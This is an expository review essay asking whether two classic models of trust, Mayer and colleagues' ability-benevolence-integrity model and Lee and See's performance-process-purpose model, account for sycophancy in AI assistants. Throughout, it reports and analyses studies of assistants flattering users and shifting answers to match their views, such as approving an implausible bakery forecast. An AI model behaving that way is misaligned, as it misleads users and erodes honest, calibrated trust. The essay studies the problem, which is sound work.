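# Agreement-seeking AI assistants in the ability-benevolence-integrity and performance-process-purpose models of trust

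## The two trust models and their factors

Psychologists and management scholars first studied why people entrust things they care about to other people. Engineers joined them once pilots and plant operators had begun to hand tasks over to machines. Two of the resulting models still frame much of the research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) explains trust in a person by the ability, benevolence and integrity that the trusting party perceives in them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains trust in a machine by information about its performance, process and purpose.

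AI assistants such as ChatGPT often fit their answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear, beyond what the evidence supports. This behaviour is called sycophancy or agreement-seeking, and neither trust model has a factor for it. Whether either model needs one depends on whether the definitions of its existing factors already cover the behaviour.

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, describe the two models as those that have most shaped psychology's discussion of trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a scoping review of papers from two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, lists both among the definitions that researchers still use. The review also cautions that theories from the study of organisations may not capture phenomena such as the one-sided attachments people now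 form to AI systems.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues wrote about workplaces at a time when American firms were moving to self-directed teams. A supervisor cannot watch everybody's work in such teams, so trust had to replace some of the supervision. Mayer and colleagues found earlier research muddled, largely because it failed to distinguish the things that produce trust, trust itself, and the things people do once they trust. Their model separates the three. The trustor (the party who trusts) perceives certain qualities in the trustee (the party who is trusted), and these perceptions are the antecedents of trust. Trust is the resulting state of the trustor, which may or may not lead to risky action.

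Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. The definition applies only to an identifiable trustee whom the trustor perceives to act "with volition". A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on rain, but Mayer and colleagues deny that the farmer trusts the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. An AI assistant can meet the volition condition because perceived volition is enough, and a user can perceive volition in a chatbot whether or not it has any.

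The definition also distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but a sensible employee would not trust that boss with bad news. Two colleagues may cooperate only because a powerful manager would punish either of them for a betrayal. Neither is then taking much of a risk, so they can work together without trust.

Ability, the first of the three factors that make a trustee seem worth the risk, is the group of "skills, competencies, and characteristics" that let a party "have influence within some specific domain". Because ability is specific to a domain, colleagues may trust an engineer with a difficult technical analysis but not with making the first call to an important customer.

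Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to "do good to the trustor, aside from an egocentric profit motive". It implies that the trustee is attached to this particular trustor. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé with no duty to do so and no outside reward. Mayer and colleagues also connect benevolence with honesty, because the trustee has less motive to lie in a more benevolent relationship.

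A trustor sees integrity in a trustee who keeps to "a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable". Someone who pursues profit at all costs follows a principle, but a trustor who rejects that principle will not see that person as having integrity. People judge integrity from the consistency of the trustee's past actions, what others report, signs of a sense of justice, and how well the trustee's words match their actions. Consistency alone is not enough, since a trustee can be consistently selfish.

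All three factors are the trustor's perceptions, although their names sound like facts about the trustee. An incompetent, indifferent and unprincipled trustee can still rank high on all three if the trustor has the wrong impression.

Mayer and colleagues argue that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, using the example of an employee considering a possible mentor. A manager's knowledge of the profession, the company and its politics shows only that the manager could help. A reputation for honourable dealing gives the employee good reason to believe in the manager's integrity, but an honest person may not know how to advance somebody's career. Even a manager with both great ability and well-known integrity might not earn the employee's trust if the manager has no particular attachment to the employee. If the employee confesses to a mistake, such a manager may use the information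 in whatever way helps the company most. Benevolence alone is not enough either, because a well-meaning mentor who does not know who in the organisation should hear what can do the protégé serious harm.

The same paper then gives a harder case. A highly able manager shows little integrity in dealings with other people but has become attached to one employee, and keeps finding resources for that employee at the others' expense. The manager's benevolence suggests that the employee has nothing to fear, but the doubtful integrity suggests that the manager will eventually treat this employee badly too. Mayer and colleagues leave open whether the employee should trust the manager. They think the answer depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust, a stable trait that makes some people readier than others to trust anyone. Propensity determines how much a person trusts a stranger before knowing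 anything about them, and it can also strengthen the effect of the three factors once information is available.

Trust is therefore a function of four inputs:

*T* = *f*(*A*, *B*, *I*, *P*)

Here *A*, *B* and *I* are perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and *P* is propensity. Mayer and colleagues never specify *f*. If the factors were added, high benevolence could make up for low integrity, whereas if they were multiplied, a factor near zero would keep the result low even if the others were high. The mentor example suggests multiplication, because a perceived lack of any one factor can undermine trust. The example of the favoured employee suggests addition, or at least allows for it. Mayer and colleagues claim only that the three factors together explain "a major portion of trustworthiness".

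Trust in this sense is a willingness, and it involves no risk until the trustor acts on it. Mayer and colleagues call acting on it risk taking in relationship. Under their rule, the trustor compares trust, *T*, with the risk perceived in the situation, *R*, and takes the risk if *T* > *R*. Perceived risk covers only the stakes and odds that don't depend on the trustee. A supervisor with the same trust in an employee throughout might let the employee handle a minor account but not a major one. *T* and *R* have no common scale, so the rule describes the decision but can't be used to calculate it.

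The outcome then affects the supervisor's trust at the next interaction by changing how the supervisor perceives the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity. Handling the account well improves the supervisor's view of the employee, and botching it worsens that view. Depending on the situation, the supervisor may attribute a poor result to lack of skill, lack of care or lack of principle. Different trustors can therefore treat the same event as evidence about different factors, which causes much of the difficulty in placing agreement-seeking.

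Mayer and colleagues limit their model to one-way trust between one trustor and one trustee within an organisation, and they caution that its propositions "may not generalize" to other settings. Applying the model to an AI assistant means generalising it beyond that scope.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See set out to explain how trust contributes to two failures in how people use automation, known in the automation literature as misuse and disuse. Misuse is depending on automation when one should not. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation when it would be better to use it, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively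 selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", which describes an AI assistant well enough.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues instead treat trust as a willingness. Lee and See rely on a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour when circumstances allow. As an attitude, trust comes between an operator's beliefs about the machine and the intention to use it.

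The beliefs draw on three kinds of information. Performance information describes what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable, predictable and able it is. Process information describes how the automation works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Operators tend to trust a machine whose workings they can understand. Purpose information describes why designers built the automation. Strictly defined, purpose is the degree to which people are using the machine within "the realm of the designer's intent".

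That last definition is odd because it concerns how people use a machine, while the other two concern the machine itself. Lee and See then give purpose a broader, more personal meaning. They write that it corresponds to faith and benevolence and reflects a perception that the trustee has a positive orientation toward the trustor. They recognize that this is hard to apply to machines, which they say lack intentions. Part of their answer is that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. They add that people may attribute motives to automation anyway, increasingly so as it becomes sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech. That was an edge case when they wrote in 2004, but it is the ordinary case for conversational assistants.

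The three kinds of information are levels of abstraction, from observable behaviour at the bottom to intentions at the top, and people reason from one level to another. An operator who has only watched a machine run can infer something about how it works, and from that something about what its designers intended. An operator who knows what a machine is for can also guess how it works, and then how well it will perform. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict with what the operator observes or with each other. Lee and See give the example of a manager whose stated intentions and actions do not match, which is particularly damaging to trust.

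Trust that rests on several levels is more robust than trust that rests on only one, which can be volatile. Trust that comes from understanding a trustee's motives is also less fragile than trust that comes from a good record alone. Users of AI assistants are poorly placed to form these stronger kinds of trust, because the process is opaque to nearly all of them and what they know of the purpose comes from the company's own account. They must infer most of what they believe about process and purpose from the answers they see.

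### How the factors correspond

Lee and See sort the factors in 14 earlier accounts of trust under performance, process and purpose. The three factors of Mayer and colleagues are among them, and each falls under a different heading.

| Factor in Mayer and colleagues | What the trustor perceives | Counterpart in Lee and See | What the information describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skill and influence in a specific domain | Performance | What the automation does |
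| Integrity | Adherence to principles the trustor accepts | Process | How the automation works |
| Benevolence | A wish to do the trustor good | Purpose | Why somebody built the automation |

The factors in the first row match closely. Those in the second match more loosely, because an algorithm can suit its task perfectly without following any moral principle. The main link between them is the idea of consistent conduct. One paper groups value congruence, the perceived match between the trustee's values and the trustor's, with integrity, while the other groups it with purpose.

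The wording for benevolence, in the third row, changes between the two papers. For Mayer and colleagues, a benevolent trustee wants to do the trustor good. Lee and See summarise this as the extent to which the trustee's "intents and motivations" are "aligned with those of the trustor". Two investors in the same company can have aligned motives without caring about each other, and a father who takes the car keys from his drunken son wants the son's good but opposes his intentions. Mayer and colleagues discuss cases like the investors', where a trustee's own motives happen to produce what the trustor desires, and class them as cooperation that needs no trust.

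Lee and See's phrase "positive orientation toward the trustor" is very nearly Mayer's own, so they did not abandon the older meaning. But purpose, as they describe it, covers both a trustee who wants what is good for the trustor and one who wants what the trustor wants. In a control room the two aims seldom differ, because the operator of a pump wants the pump to work. They can differ a great deal when an assistant answers questions about the user's health, business plan or marriage.

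### Calibration, and trust without reliance

Lee and See's main addition to the earlier model is a standard for how much trust is right. Mayer and colleagues explain why trust rises and falls, while Lee and See also ask whether a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities. They call this match calibration. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. They therefore advise engineers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

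Two further measures, resolution and specificity, refine the idea. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user's trust has poor resolution if they trust an assistant that answers 95% of questions correctly barely more than one that answers 60% correctly. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Lee and See report that in experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Users whose trust is this specific would trust an assistant's arithmetic and its medical advice to different extents.

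Trust also changes gradually, declining after a fault and recovering after a repair. A first-order differential equation can describe this pattern, in which the effect of the fault is largest at first and then fades exponentially. In work by Lee and a colleague, a time-series equation of this kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. As in the earlier model, there is a feedback loop. People learn about a machine mostly by using it, so an operator who distrusts it and leaves it switched off gathers no evidence that could restore trust. As a result, two people with slightly different first impressions can end up with very different levels of trust.

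Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they stress that trust guides reliance without determining it. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the machine and lack of time also affect whether people rely on it. Self-confidence does too, since operators who trust themselves more than the controller tend to switch to manual control.

One paper defines trust as an attitude and the other as a willingness, so researchers who cite both can easily misunderstand each other. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, propose a way to reconcile the two. A driver may sincerely say that the navigation system picks good routes and still stay on the usual road. On their account, the driver weighs an attitude, perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk to form an intention, and they reserve the word "trust" for that intention. This makes experiments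 easier to compare, but it alters the older model somewhat by moving trust from before the comparison with risk, where Mayer and colleagues put it, to after. In both models, neither the attitude nor the intention is the same as use.

Much research on AI ignores the difference between trust and reliance. Baltes and colleagues found that studies of programming assistants often measure trust by how often developers accept suggestions, although many developers say they distrust the accuracy of these tools and use them anyway. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted their instructors and teaching assistants more than AI but relied on AI more. Credibility shaped whom they trusted, while social factors, including barriers to approaching a human expert, shaped where they went for help. Interviews cannot show how common it is for people to rely more on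 a source they trust less.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and concluded that a trust rating also doesn't show whether reliance is appropriate. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results but is still relying on it inappropriately, because they are merely complying.

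Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) show how badly calibration can fail with an AI assistant. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two options and an objectively correct answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and could change their answers after each conversation. In the first experiment, the adviser was an AI assistant that argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each round. The second experiment withheld that feedback.

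With feedback, people followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The learning loop in both trust models depends on the trustor learning the outcomes, and it stopped working here when outcomes were hidden. Jones and colleagues often write "trust" where they measured persuasion, which Lee and See would call reliance. They measured trust as an attitude separately, in a survey after the conversations that asked participants how far they trusted the assistant.

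## What agreement-seeking is and how it differs from warmth and praise

A single answer rarely shows whether an assistant is agreement-seeking, because honest agreement and agreement that merely suits the user can be worded identically. Telling them apart requires knowing what the assistant would have told a user with the opposite view.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan for a bakery and says the forecast of 500 customers a day looks about right, although the plan's own appendix notes that a similar bakery one street away serves about 150. A tester could give the assistant the same plan but have the user say they suspect the forecast is too high. An assistant that approves the forecast after the first remark and criticises it after the second is agreement-seeking. One that approves it both times has misjudged the plan, but not because of the user's opinion. A user who sees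 only one reply can't tell these two assistants apart, and may mistake deference for poor skill or the reverse.

### The counterfactual test

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, treat sycophancy as a causal claim: the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently had the user taken the other side. To measure it, they add a remark to a question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then swap it for a matching remark that pushes the other way. Their score is

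*S* = log₁₀ [(*P*(toward) + *τ*) / (*P*(away) + *τ*)]

*P*(toward) is the share of questions on which the model gives that answer when the remark favours it, and *P*(away) is the share when the remark opposes it. The tiny constant *τ* prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the remarks make no difference. A score of 1 means the model gives the answer ten times as often when the remark favours it as when the remark opposes it.

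On moral disputes from an online forum, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (roughly a threefold difference), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13. Scores generally rose as the user sounded more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero on a set of debate questions, so its answers still depended on the user's view but leaned away from it. The method works without a known correct answer, so it can cover moral and personal questions. But Bhalla and Gligorić allowed the models only one-word answers, which can't show whether an assistant serves a user's view by leaving out an objection or choosing which facts to stress.

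An assistant that condemned every business plan would pass this test. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore uses a definition with two conditions. The answer must stay the same when somebody merely asserts authority, and it must change when the evidence changes. The definition counts failing either condition as sycophancy, which stretches the word, since an assistant that ignores evidence is stubborn rather than agreeable. But the second condition is needed to distinguish an independent adviser from one that never changes its answer.

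A harder problem is that the user's opinion can itself be evidence. If the user has run a shop on that street for ten years, their confidence in the forecast deserves some weight. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy about facts means giving such evidence too much weight. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user, and somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

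The same study shows how a low sycophancy score can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Part of Opus 5's apparent independence from the user is therefore a tendency to keep its first answer no matter who objects.

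The definition of agreement-seeking must therefore include "beyond what the evidence supports". *BASIL* (2025) makes this phrase precise with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a belief should move in response to evidence of a given strength. Sycophancy increased a model's error when the model had already moved too far, but usually reduced it by accident when the model had moved too little, so an agreement-seeking answer may even be the more accurate one. In ordinary conversation nobody has the numbers that Bayes' rule requires, and Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise deserves. The bakery forecast is an easier case, because a bare remark that it looks right can't outweigh the figure in the appendix.

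### Agreement without a motive

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines AI sycophancy as a tendency to validate, amplify or align with a user's assertions excessively or uncritically. The paper rejects the comparison with a human sycophant who wants approval, although the word "seeking" suggests it. An employee who flatters a supervisor has something to gain, knows the supervisor's rank and temperament, and may steer the conversation towards an opening for praise. An assistant has no career to advance, and the paper attributes its agreement to training data, training objectives and design choices. The assistant usually agrees after the user has stated a view, instead of anticipating it, and rarely has an audience beyond the user.

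The result is alignment without understanding: the reply matches the user's words or feelings, but the assistant doesn't grasp the person's situation. Du and colleagues contrast this with empathy, which involves taking another person's perspective. A companion chatbot that recalls last week's stressful meeting may make a user feel uniquely understood, but Du and colleagues attribute this effect to stored memory and statistical inference. They assume that the assistant lacks understanding and do not test for it. The counterfactual test doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares only answers.

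Du and colleagues also sort sycophancy by whether the assistant matches the user's factual claims, judgments or feelings. It is informational when an assistant confirms a user's false belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, cognitive when it endorses a student's conclusion that one failed exam has ruined their future, and affective when it tells a furious user that anybody would feel the same. Approving the bakery forecast is mainly cognitive, since it endorses a judgment about the future. Du and colleagues expect more harm when the assistant personalises its agreement, such as by citing the user's background in finance, but less when it follows its agreement with a probing question, such as how the user arrived at 500 customers. Both are propositions for later experiments to test.

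Some experimental evidence on the approval question comes from Shapira and colleagues, who told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, so the models did not seem to be adjusting to an audience. However, the instructions in both conditions said that only factual correctness would count, which gave the models little reason to seek the user's approval. A tendency already learned in training might also persist when the user would not see the answer.

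*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because researchers can seldom observe intent. "Agreement-seeking" is best read the same way. Users may still perceive a motive, and in Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on such perceptions.

### Warmth, politeness and the user's goals

Few readers can apply the counterfactual test, which requires rerunning the conversation with the opposite opinion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for judging a single reply. The reply is sycophantic if the user has given a cue, the reply moves towards that cue, and as a result it loses accuracy, scrutiny, completeness or a needed correction. Politeness, warmth and fitting empathy do not meet the rule by themselves. For example, a reply can express enthusiasm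 about the user's plan to open a bakery and then explain why the forecast fails, without being sycophantic. The rule is less decisive than the counterfactual test, because a reply that approves the forecast out of incompetence could also meet it.

An assistant can also be agreement-seeking when the user has stated no view. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. An assistant that confidently says she will is matching the user's hope rather than a belief. The Model Spec prohibits even white lies of this kind. Stance adaptation, changing the substance of an answer to match the user's view, is therefore only one form of agreement-seeking, although experiments can test it most cleanly.

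Tailoring is legitimate when it responds to what the user is trying to do. Under the Model Spec, the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not vary with the user's phrasing, but much else may. Someone who must repay a bank loan should get different advice about opening the bakery from someone who wants a hobby and can afford to lose the money, but both should be told that 500 customers a day is implausible. If a user asks for the strongest possible case for the plan, a one-sided answer does not mislead them, because they asked for one.

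Researchers can vary agreement without varying warmth. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used assistants with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. One assistant affirmed participants' views and another stayed impartial. Some experiments added an assistant that challenged participants' views.

Warmth and agreement-seeking are different, but training a model for one may also produce some of the other. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer responses and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report in a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute that the warmer models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

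### Praise, and four replies to one plan

Flattery is praise of the user that does not depend on merit. Detecting it takes a different comparison, in which the same user submits work of varying quality. If a careless plan and an excellent one get the same compliments, the compliments are flattery. An assistant could flatter every user this way without ever changing its assessment of a forecast.

Stance adaptation and flattery can therefore occur together or separately. If the user has called the bakery plan's forecast about right, four assistants reading the plan could each respond with a different combination of the two, including neither. Sun and Wang varied the same two features independently in an experiment on trust.

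| | Keeps the criticism | Drops the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral tone** | The *plain critic* writes that the forecast is more than three times the neighbouring bakery's trade and needs redoing. | The *plain agreer* writes that the forecast is reasonable and moves on to the lease. |
| **Praise** | The *praising critic* writes that the user has a rare gift for business, and that the forecast is far too high. | The *praising agreer* writes that the user has a rare gift for business, and that the forecast is reasonable. |

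Both praising assistants flatter the user, because nothing in the plan supports the claim about a rare gift. Both agreers adapt their stance to the user's, because they would have criticised the forecast if the user had doubted it. The user gets the warning they need from the praising critic but not from the plain agreer, which offers no compliments.

Praise and agreement with false claims can also be changed separately inside language models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between replies that showed a behaviour and replies that did not, then added that difference to the model's activity while it was answering. Adding the difference for praise increased praise and left agreement with false claims almost unchanged. Adding the difference for agreement with false claims increased such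 agreement, with little effect on praise or on agreement with true claims. The main tests used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and the researchers had inserted the praise themselves, but the behaviours were also separable in harder, multi-turn conversations. Shapira and colleagues likewise found no consistent evidence that agreement with false claims shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback on users' work.

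Researchers nonetheless call both agreement-seeking and praise "sycophancy". Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3, highly non-sycophantic, to +3, highly sycophantic. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, higher than the 1.34 for shifting to match the user's stance on a personal conflict, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21. Experts disagreed considerably about each behaviour, but by the average ratings the praising critic counts as sycophantic despite giving sound advice. Benchmarks also use the word for different behaviours. One that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested, while another that tests validation and framing in personal advice ranked it the least.

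### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Most of this research measures what models do. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) objected that the research had left out how people perceive the behaviour, which is what matters for trust. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire to measure these perceptions.

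They wrote 30 candidate statements, drawing on earlier research and dictionary definitions, and tested them on 877 people in three samples of 291, 291 and 295. Each participant read a conversation between a chatbot and another person, then rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. Study 1 used conversations about stress, and its results were used to remove weak statements. Study 2 used conversations about moral or personal matters, in which the chatbot was instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to rate alike, yielded eight statements in three groups. Study 3 tested this grouping on new participants and conversations. The three-group model fitted the data acceptably on all but one measure, and far better than a single-factor model.

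Participants also rated three statements about trust, such as "I can trust B", where B was the chatbot. The last two columns give the correlation between trust and each factor.

| Factor | Statements about the chatbot | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint; disagreed with the user's points (reversed); questioned the user's assumptions (reversed) | −0.01 | 0.02 |
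| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery; appeared eager to please; prioritised getting into the user's good graces | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; appeared excited to engage | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| All eight statements | | −0.08 | −0.11 |

The bottom row shows almost no relation between total sycophancy and trust because the total combines a factor that goes with lower trust, one that goes with higher trust and one with no clear relation to it. Different kinds of assistants could also get the same total. Uncritical agreement and obsequiousness contribute three statements each, so the plain agreer, which is high on uncritical agreement and low on obsequiousness, could score the same as the praising critic, which has the opposite profile.

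Agreement-seeking may still affect trust, even though the correlations for uncritical agreement are near zero. The three statements measure whether the chatbot sided with the user, not whether it would also have done so if the user had held the opposite view. An assistant that agrees with a user who is right scores as high as one that approves a bad forecast. Rehani and colleagues also note that agreement can be appropriate or inappropriate depending on the context. If some raters thought the agreement was deserved and trusted the chatbot more, while others thought it was undeserved and trusted it less, these reactions would cancel out.

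The obsequiousness statements refer to a motive, since raters have to judge whether the chatbot was eager to please or courting the user's favour. The negative correlation for obsequiousness therefore concerns perceived approval-seeking at least as much as praise. Excitement is closer to ordinary warmth and had the strongest correlation with perceived empathy (0.45 in both studies).

None of these correlations establishes a cause. Even the largest, −0.34, accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust, and it could arise because people who already distrust a chatbot read its compliments as flattery. Rehani and colleagues did manipulate the chatbot's behaviour, but the agreeable version scored higher on all three factors, so a difference in trust between the two versions could not be attributed to any one of them. In Study 2, the agreeable version averaged 4.46 on uncritical agreement,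 compared with 2.70 for the other version, 3.82 against 2.17 on obsequiousness, and 3.93 against 3.51 on excitement.

All the raters were also reading other people's conversations. Rehani and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to notice for the person receiving it, who may take the agreement as a sign that their reasoning makes sense. The bakery's owner might well trust the assistant that praises and agrees more than an onlooker would.

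## Why neither model has a separate factor for agreement

Psychologists had shown long before 1995 that people like those who resemble them, and both trust papers cite research on the subject. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who thinks better of a new supervisor because the two share attitudes. Both models therefore have some place for an agreeable trustee, since they divide the elements of agreeableness among their existing factors. They leave out a trustee whose opinions depend on the trustor's, and Lee and See gave a reason for treating machines as incapable of that.

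### Similarity at work

Mayer and colleagues begin by citing a projection that minority workers would make up more than 25% of the American workforce by 2000, up from 17% in the late 1980s. People from very different backgrounds would have to work closely together without similarity to make them like each other. The paper aims to explain how they could build trust "through means other than interpersonal similarity". Where people were not similar, trust had to replace similarity as the basis for working together, so a factor for similarity would have been little help.

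The earlier literature offered candidates for such a factor. In a table of antecedents from 23 earlier works, Mayer and colleagues list "personal attraction", from a 1967 paper by Giffin, and "shared values", from a 1986 survey analysis by Hart and colleagues. Mayer and colleagues count other items from the same two works towards their own factors, such as Giffin's expertness towards ability and Hart's openness towards integrity, but they never say where attraction or shared values belong.

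Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argue that ability, benevolence and integrity cover the other proposed conditions of trust, so their model needs no more factors. Their main example is Butler's 1991 list of ten conditions. If a trustor found a trustee lacking in any of the ten, they argue, the trustor would also think less of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity. The condition closest to agreement is receptivity, roughly a willingness to take in another person's ideas, and they place it under benevolence.

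This argument deals only with too little receptivity. A supervisor who never takes up an employee's ideas may well seem uncaring, but the paper does not consider how too much receptivity would affect the three perceptions, as when an agreement-seeking adviser takes up every idea.

Mayer and colleagues return to similarity near the end of the paper, in a passage on context. They say an employee who sees a new supervisor as having similar attitudes and preferences will perceive more benevolence in that supervisor. They support this with the same two works, from 1956 and 1978, that they cite at the start for the link between similarity and attraction. Similarity therefore raises perceived benevolence but has no term of its own in their formula.

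The supervisor in that passage shares the employee's attitudes and would presumably hold them whoever the employee was. An agreement-seeking supervisor would adopt the attitudes of each employee. Because benevolence in the model is a perception, adopted attitudes should raise it as much as real ones, at least until the employee hears the supervisor tell a colleague the opposite.

The paper's choice of examples may partly explain why it doesn't discuss people who agree with the boss. The office setting doesn't explain the omission, since offices have always had such people. In the most developed examples, the trustee is a mentor or manager, who has little need for a junior employee's approval. Employees have more reason to please, but they appear as trustees mainly when they carry out a task, such as handling an important account, where the result matters more than their opinions.

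### Congeniality, tact and etiquette

Lee and See mention similarity on their first page as evidence that people respond to technology socially. Software that uses phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant users, while submissive users tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this".

*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) describes an early experiment on this effect. The researchers used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then paired each at random with a dominant or a submissive computer for a problem-solving task. Both computers conveyed the same information. The dominant one made assertions and gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions and made suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second.

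Overall, people did not rate either computer as more competent. But they rated a computer as more competent and friendlier when its style matched their own personality, and they were also more satisfied with their own performance. With only 12 people in each combination, the size of the effect is uncertain. The computers matched people in manner alone, and by chance. They did not adjust to the user or adopt the user's opinions, so the experiment concerns similarity rather than agreement-seeking.

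Parts of agreeableness also appear in the table where Lee and See sort the factors from 14 earlier accounts. Three of these come from a 1993 account by Moorman, Deshpande and Zaltman. Lee and See put congeniality under performance, with expertise and timeliness, and put sincerity and tactfulness under process, but give no reason. Performance is supposed to describe how well the automation achieves the operator's goals, so congeniality fits there only if pleasant dealings are one of those goals. That may be true for a client who works with the same consultant for months, but it isn't for someone who needs to know whether two medicines interact.

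The table below shows where the two papers place the qualities most relevant to agreement. A dash means the paper does not place that quality.

| Quality of the trustee | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attraction | Listed, but under no factor | – |
| Shared values | Listed, but under no factor | – |
| Receptivity | Benevolence | – |
| Loyalty | Benevolence | Purpose |
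| Having no motive to lie | Benevolence | Purpose |
| Value congruence | Integrity | Purpose |
| Congeniality | – | Performance |
| Tactfulness | – | Process |
| Sincerity | – | Process |

An assistant that approves a bad business plan to spare the user's feelings is congenial and tactful but insincere. It gains on performance under this sorting, and both gains and loses on process. The sorting summarised other people's factors and was not designed for a single behaviour that raises some of them by lowering others.

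Lee and See also describe how agreeable behaviour can affect trust without giving the user any information about performance, process or purpose. They say people come to trust through three processes. In the analytic process, people weigh evidence about the trustee. In the analogical process, they put the trustee in a category and expect what is typical of it, as when people trust an engineer because of how society trains and regulates engineers. In the affective process, they respond with feeling when the trustee meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See argue that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse, and that trust is ultimately an affective response.

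Lee and See's discussion of computer etiquette, an idea from a 2002 paper by Miller, belongs mainly to the analogical process. People use a machine's etiquette to assign it to a category, then predict its performance from that category. The prediction can be wrong, and Lee and See warn that designers who build in etiquette could produce inappropriate trust. An assistant with the manner of a considerate doctor might gain the trust that people give to doctors. The warning could extend to an assistant that agrees with people, but the paper discusses manners, not the content of advice.

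### The symmetry argument

The main reason for the omission appears where Lee and See ask how far research on trust between people applies to machines. They note that machines lack intentions, and that trust between people is often part of an exchange in which a person may behave well to get a favourable response. Each person is aware of what the other does, intends and trusts, so "how one is perceived by the other influences behavior". Lee and See call this the symmetry of interpersonal trust and say that trust between people and machines lacks it.

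Seeking agreement is one way of responding to how others perceive you. For example, a colleague who notices that they are losing the boss's goodwill by being candid might start to agree more. If machines never adjust to how people see them, a theory of trust in machines doesn't need a factor for agreement-seeking.

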